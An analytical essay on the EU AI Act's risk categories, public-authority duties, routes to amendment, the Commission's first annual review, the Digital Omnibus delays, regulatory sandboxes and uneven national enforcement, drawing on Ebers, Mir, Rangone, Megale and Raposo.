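Ebers develops the general critique in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a study publicised by CCIA, a technology industry association. Like Rangone and Megale, Ebers supports risk-based regulation and thinks the Act departs from it by using closed categories. But Ebers worries more about unnecessary burdens, while they focus on gaps in protection. A tool that finds duplicate records can fall within Annex III merely because of the sector where it is used, and its provider must then show that it qualifies for the exemption.

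Ebers also objects that the AI Act does not properly weigh benefits against risks. An AI system that helps diagnose patients may be more accurate than its alternatives but harder for doctors to understand. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer show that the benefits of a device outweigh its risks. Ebers finds it unclear whether the Act allows the same trade-off.

The evidence behind the categories is also weak. According to Ebers, no official document explains how the Commission applied its criteria when it first chose the areas in Annex III, and Parliament and the Council added more with little or no justification. This supports the Scrutiny Board's early complaint. The chosen areas may still be right, since few people would call asylum or policing low-risk.

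Ebers is less persuasive in arguing that the Act's definition of AI is too broad because it includes simple, predictable software, which poses fewer risks than machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Megale describes in a 2024 chapter written with Rangone, is a reason to be cautious about this claim. The system spread welfare recipients' yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights, compared the result with what they had reported, and automatically issued debt notices when the figures differed. A class action ended in a settlement of more than A$1.8 billion.

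A European version of Robodebt might not fall under the AI Act. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and Robodebt's averaging formula may well fit that description. An assessment of the actual risk would have identified the problem more reliably than any definition of AI.

### Mir on public authorities

Oriol Mir, an administrative lawyer at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, considers the Act a remarkable step forward because most entries on its high-risk list mainly concern public authorities, in areas such as asylum, benefits and policing. He understands why colleagues may find it disappointing, since it has no chapter on public authorities and imposes few or no duties for most of the AI systems they use.

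Before first using most of these systems, an authority must assess their effect on fundamental rights and register the use in a database, where police and migration entries are kept in a non-public section. People significantly affected by a decision based on such a system have a right to an explanation. An authority that orders a custom-made system counts as the provider and cannot leave the legal responsibility to its contractor.

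These duties apply even when an official makes the final decision, if the system materially influences it. Mir approves of this because people often defer to a machine's suggestion. Rangone has the same worry about law-making, but the Act does not apply the same test there. A person refused a benefit on the basis of a high-risk system gets an explanation, but if a ministry's tool misclassifies someone's objection to a proposed law as support, they may never learn that the ministry used it.

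Mir also describes the Act as a "regulatory shield" for systems outside the high-risk category, because member states may not impose extra duties on their development that restrict free movement in the EU. But states may still set stricter rules for how their own authorities use AI, for instance by extending registration to systems that are not high-risk. The 100 people in the invented consultation could then learn from the register that a machine had sorted their comments, but the 15 objectors whose comments were misclassified would not learn of the error from it.

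## Amendment, sandboxes, review and enforcement after adoption

Bringing the ministry's comment-sorting tool under the AI Act's high-risk rules would probably require new legislation. The quicker ways to change the Act each apply to only part of it.

| Route | Who acts | What can change | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission | How authorities and companies read the existing rules | No legislative procedure |
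| Delegated acts under Article 7 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The uses listed within the eight areas of Annex III | Three months for objections, or six if either institution asks for more time |
| Codes of conduct | Companies, public bodies or organisations that represent them | What the signatories promise to do | As soon as they agree |
| New legislation, with or without a review under Article 112 | The Commission proposes; Parliament and the Council decide | Anything, including prohibitions and new areas | Under eight months for the Digital Omnibus on AI, over three years for the original Act |

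### What the Commission can change by itself

A delegated act lets the Commission change limited parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. Under Article 7, the Commission can add, modify or remove uses in Annex III. A new use must belong to one of the existing areas, such as education or employment, and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection for people.

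The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the Act's lists, notes that debt-collection software might fit an existing area. If evidence of comparable harm emerged, the Commission could add this use without new legislation.

The 2026 amendment also lets the Commission limit the duties on AI in certain regulated products where product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission must adopt the acts that limit these duties by 2 August 2027, but it can wait indefinitely before adding a use under Article 7, which sets no deadline.

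In his part of the 2025 article by Rangone and Megale, Megale argues that a delegated act could not cover AI used in law-making. He reads "democratic processes", the nearest area in Annex III, as voting and taking part in decisions, not drafting laws. His argument is convincing for a drafting tool but less so for the comment tool, because a public consultation is a way of taking part in a decision. The Commission could at least try to list comment tools, though it would risk a legal challenge.

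Otherwise, legislators would have to extend the area or add a new one. The Act's review clause, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2028 on whether that is necessary. Parliament and the Council would then need time to negotiate. The Commission may propose a change earlier, but if it keeps to the timetable, high-risk duties are unlikely to apply to the comment tool before 2029.

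### Guidelines and codes instead of national rules

In the conclusion to her 2025 article, Rangone considers it pointless for now to replace the Act's method of sorting risks because legislators have already put so much time and political effort into the Act. Legislators were later willing to reopen it through the Omnibus, but they left Articles 7 and 112 unchanged.

Rangone prefers two European measures. The Commission could issue guidelines where the Act is unclear, for example on whether a tool that drafts laws "interacts" with people and so triggers a transparency duty. Parliaments and regulators could also sign codes of conduct, which are voluntary commitments to apply some of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. She suggests such a code could include an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights.

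Megale adds that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organisation of national parliaments, could help draw up a code for law-making. Under the Act, codes should have clear objectives and indicators to measure whether signatories meet them. For the comment tool, one indicator might be the share of comments that an official had read in the original.

Guidelines can explain existing duties but not create new ones, and a code binds only those who sign it. A ministry that does not want its tool examined can decline to sign. A company may sign to win its customers' trust, but a ministry lacks that incentive. The Commission does not have to evaluate whether codes work until August 2028.

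Rangone's alternative is national rules on how public authorities use AI, or rules that parliaments and regulators write for themselves. She ranks this option lower because safeguards would differ from country to country. She also points out that the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act, cannot review national measures, although its data protection counterpart can.

This argument is strong for products sold across the EU but weaker for law-making, because a ministry's comment tool mostly affects that country's own consultations. National and local measures can also arrive sooner. In *A Regulatory Reboot Cannot Neglect Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier essay for The Regulatory Review, Rangone herself praises Helsinki's public register of the city's AI systems. She also notes that France has required executive agencies since 2016 to disclose whether they used an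 algorithm to reach an administrative decision. A national disclosure rule could serve until a European code exists, and it would also bind ministries that would never sign such a code.

### The first annual review

The Commission must assess once a year whether the list of prohibited practices or the uses in Annex III need to change. It delivered its first report on 20 May 2026. It asked member states for evidence, held a public consultation that drew 547 responses, and examined 3,791 incidents in an OECD database.

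Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. The Commission examined about 30% in more detail. Roughly two thirds of these involved practices that were prohibited or might deserve prohibition, and the rest involved areas in Annex III.

It proposed no change to Annex III but found one gap in the prohibitions, which the Act's ninth prohibition now fills. It also marked several uses for further monitoring, including emotional-support chatbots and tenant-screening software.

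The legislators had already acted on the gap. According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups and its partners, negotiators agreed on the final text of the Omnibus on 7 May, 13 days before the Commission delivered its report. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* page, which presents the same analysis, objects that the new ban bypassed the Act's review mechanism. The objection is fair on procedure, but waiting would have changed little, because the review found the same gap and only legislation could close it.

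In her essay on the regulatory reboot, Rangone argues that any ex post review may lean towards deregulation or towards more regulation, and that consulting all interested stakeholders can help to correct this. She adds that such a consultation would not usually take place if an AI system carried out the review.

The Commission consulted on the lists but counted respondents who had not answered the question about a list as satisfied with it, which favours leaving the lists unchanged. About 20% suggested changes to the Annex III uses or areas, and slightly more than 10% wanted further prohibitions. Nobody can tell from these figures how many of the others approved of the lists and how many had no opinion.

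The incident data may have a similar effect. The OECD database uses AI to collect reports, mostly from the media, so it will miss harms that nobody notices. If a ministry's tool classified an objection as support, newspapers would be unlikely to report it. The Commission acknowledges that the database is incomplete. It also looked only at incidents up to 31 May 2025, so the data were a year old when the report appeared.

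Still, it would have been hard to learn much more at this stage. The prohibitions had applied since February 2025, but enforcement had not begun, and the high-risk rules did not yet apply. Most member states that gave a view thought it too early to change either list.

### Late amendments and legal certainty

Outdated law is one of Rangone's concerns in her 2026 essay for The Regulatory Review, yet she also criticises the Omnibus for changing core rules only months before they apply. These two positions seem at first to conflict.

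Rangone explains that because technology moves faster than legislation, legislators come under pressure to amend rules repeatedly, which makes regulators and companies less certain about what to prepare for. She criticizes the timing of the Omnibus and the way the Commission prepared it, but she does not say that the Act should never change.

Suppose a company that makes exam-scoring software spent a year preparing for the high-risk rules of August 2026, while its competitor did nothing. The Omnibus, which delayed those rules, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Both companies had known for months that a delay was likely, but only the first had spent money it could have spent later. Both now have a reason to put off preparing for the next deadline.

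Planned revision based on evidence would solve part of this problem. Companies that know the Commission examines the lists every year can expect changes and contribute evidence. A new entry in Annex III can usually wait for such a review, and legislators can give companies time to adapt.

A timetable is less useful when a problem arises between reviews, as it did when the technical standards were late. The law could specify in advance what happens in such cases. The Commission proposed something like this in the Omnibus. The rules for Annex III systems would have started six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and on 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose the fixed date instead. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or hope for another postponement.

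A separate amendment for the dates would also have helped. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli estimates that it could have passed in as little as a couple of months, which would have given companies an answer early in 2026. Rangone's two concerns are therefore compatible if legislators keep urgent fixes narrow and put other changes through the normal cycle.

### Did the amendment only buy time?

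The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the EU has only gained time, and she points to problems that a later deadline does not solve. The missing standards are meant to apply across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one may be almost useless in another. Few independent bodies are qualified to check a product against the AI Act and other EU laws together. She fears that a company that could not comply in 2026 for lack of a standard may still lack it when the new deadline arrives.

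Rangone credits the legislators with identifying a specific problem and fixing it through the new prohibition. She also accepts that the amendment is meant to reduce duplicate product checks, but doubts that there will be enough qualified bodies to make this work.

The first AI standard came out a month after her article, but only about a year remains to publish the others before the rules for Annex III systems apply. Her criticism is compatible with the case for the delay. Companies needed more time, and they will need more if the standards bodies and national governments do not use the 16 months they gained.

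The Good Lobby (2026), a civil society organisation, similarly argues that complicated rules hurt start-ups and civil society groups more than large technology companies, because they often cannot pay lawyers and consultants to work through them. A delay gives small firms more time, but they will still have to work through the same rules with fewer staff.

### How a sandbox works

An AI regulatory sandbox lets a company develop or test a new system for a limited time under an authority's guidance. It can support better regulation by showing officials how a rule works before they enforce it widely. Rangone does not discuss sandboxes in her 2025 article with Megale or in her two essays for The Regulatory Review.

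Take a start-up that has developed software to adapt school exercises to each pupil's results:

1. The start-up applies to the national authority that runs the sandbox. The selection criteria must be fair and transparent, and the authority must give its decision within three months. Small firms normally take part free of charge.
2. The start-up and the authority agree on a plan that sets out the tests, the time limit and the safeguards. If real pupils will use the software, the plan also covers testing in real-world conditions.
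3. The start-up runs the tests while the authority supervises and explains what the AI Act requires. Data protection officials take part if the software processes pupils' personal data. The authority can stop the tests if it finds a serious risk that the start-up cannot reduce.
4. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the start-up did, what the results were and what both sides learned. On request, it also provides written proof of the activities that the start-up completed successfully.
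5. The start-up can use these documents to help show that its product complies with the Act. Authorities and independent assessors must take them into account favourably, but the start-up still has to complete the required checks.

If the start-up follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot receive an administrative fine for breaking the Act during the tests. It remains liable for any harm, so if the software wrongly held back a group of pupils, their families could claim compensation under the ordinary rules.

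Raposo doubts that sandboxes will attract many companies, because participants accept close scrutiny in return for little more than guidance, with no tax relief or similar incentive. She may underrate the exit report, which could save a small firm time when it has to prove compliance. A large company with its own lawyers has less to gain. Companies can also test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, and the Omnibus extended this option to AI in more kinds of regulated products.

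These costs and benefits are predictions. In its first review, the Commission said it expected sandboxes to reveal gaps in the Act and problems of interpretation. The Good Lobby hopes for the same but warns that sandboxes must not become a regulatory shortcut. To find out which of them is right, authorities would need to record how many companies apply, what supervision costs, and whether participants bring safer products to market sooner than similar companies that stayed out.

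#### Later deadlines and uneven access

Each member state originally had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules apply to educational software. If the start-up applied on the first day and the authority took the full three months to decide, one month would remain for the tests. Sandboxes that open this late will also contribute little to the Commission's August 2028 report on the Act's areas and supervision.

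National sandboxes could give different advice about the same product. To avoid this, the Commission must adopt common rules on how sandboxes work, and member states may run a sandbox jointly. The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose AI models, to open an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies.

Raposo welcomes this as a solution, in principle, to a real problem. But the EU sandbox is open only to systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. If the start-up in the example had built its software on another company's model, as many small firms do, it would not qualify and so could not benefit from priority access.

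Raposo also cites a warning from the EU's data protection authorities that the proposed EU sandbox did not explicitly require their involvement. The final text partly addresses this by requiring the AI Office to cooperate closely with the relevant authorities and the Commission's common rules to cover the role of data protection authorities. It remains unclear how they will divide the work in practice.

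### Enforcement by national authorities

National authorities will still enforce most of the AI Act, and Rangone raises three concerns about this in her 2026 essay. The first is "gold-plating", where a member state adds national requirements to an EU rule and so raises the cost of complying. She describes this as a problem of transposition, which the Act does not require, but her concern still makes sense for the national laws that set penalties and organise enforcement. It also helps explain why she prefers European codes to national safeguards.

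Her second concern is that member states may apply the same rule differently. They have some freedom over penalties and exemptions from the checks that high-risk systems must pass. Rangone wants them to coordinate closely, especially in policing, migration and public security, so that nobody can use these exemptions to avoid the Act. She accepts that some variation may be useful if it lets authorities respond to local conditions, but it should not decide whether a person receives the Act's protection.

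Third, Rangone worries that authorities differ in their independence and expertise. According to her essay, Italy, Spain and Ireland have authorities under government influence, and the Commission has criticised Italy for this. Lithuania, Cyprus, Slovenia, Latvia and Luxembourg chose independent bodies, but these specialise in different fields, such as telecommunications, data protection or consumer protection. Rangone insists that authorities must be independent in practice as well as on paper.

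A regulator's independence matters most when the government itself uses the AI system. An authority that answers to ministers may deal firmly with a private company that sells exam software but hesitate to act against the police or the immigration service. Many Annex III uses concern public authorities, so this hesitation could weaken some of the Act's most important protections. A formally independent body can also fail if it has too few staff or does not understand the technology.

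Rangone expects the differences between authorities to produce conflicting interpretations, as happened under EU data protection law. She noted in 2025 that the AI Board has less power over national measures than the data protection board has, so the AI Act may be more vulnerable to this problem.

The Omnibus reduced the problem for some systems by making the AI Office solely responsible for those eligible for its sandbox. The Office can inspect companies, order them to correct a breach and fine them. A national authority that suspects one of these systems breaks the rules can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. Central enforcement should make decisions about the largest companies more consistent. But the Office belongs to the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry, so Rangone's test of substantive independence should apply to the Office too.

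#### National authorities are late

Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2025. That November, Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) quoted the head of TIC Council, which represents product testing and certification companies, as saying many states had missed the deadline. In May 2026, the Commission wrote that national authorities were still "in the process of being designated".

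Caroli considers this a more serious obstacle than the missing standards. A company can show that it complies without using a standard, but the law needs authorities to enforce it. Certification also depends on them, because member states have to approve the independent bodies that check certain high-risk systems.

The postponement gives governments until December 2027 to prepare for the first high-risk rules. It does not cover the Act's original prohibitions, which authorities have had to enforce since 2 August 2026. An employee whose company uses prohibited emotion recognition, for example, already needs a working authority to complain to.

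The Commission must report by August 2028 on the staff, money and technical resources of national authorities, and by August 2029 on whether the EU needs a separate agency to fix problems with enforcement. A full assessment of enforcement is not due until August 2031. If some national authorities remain weak, people in those countries could wait years for the review process to correct the problem.
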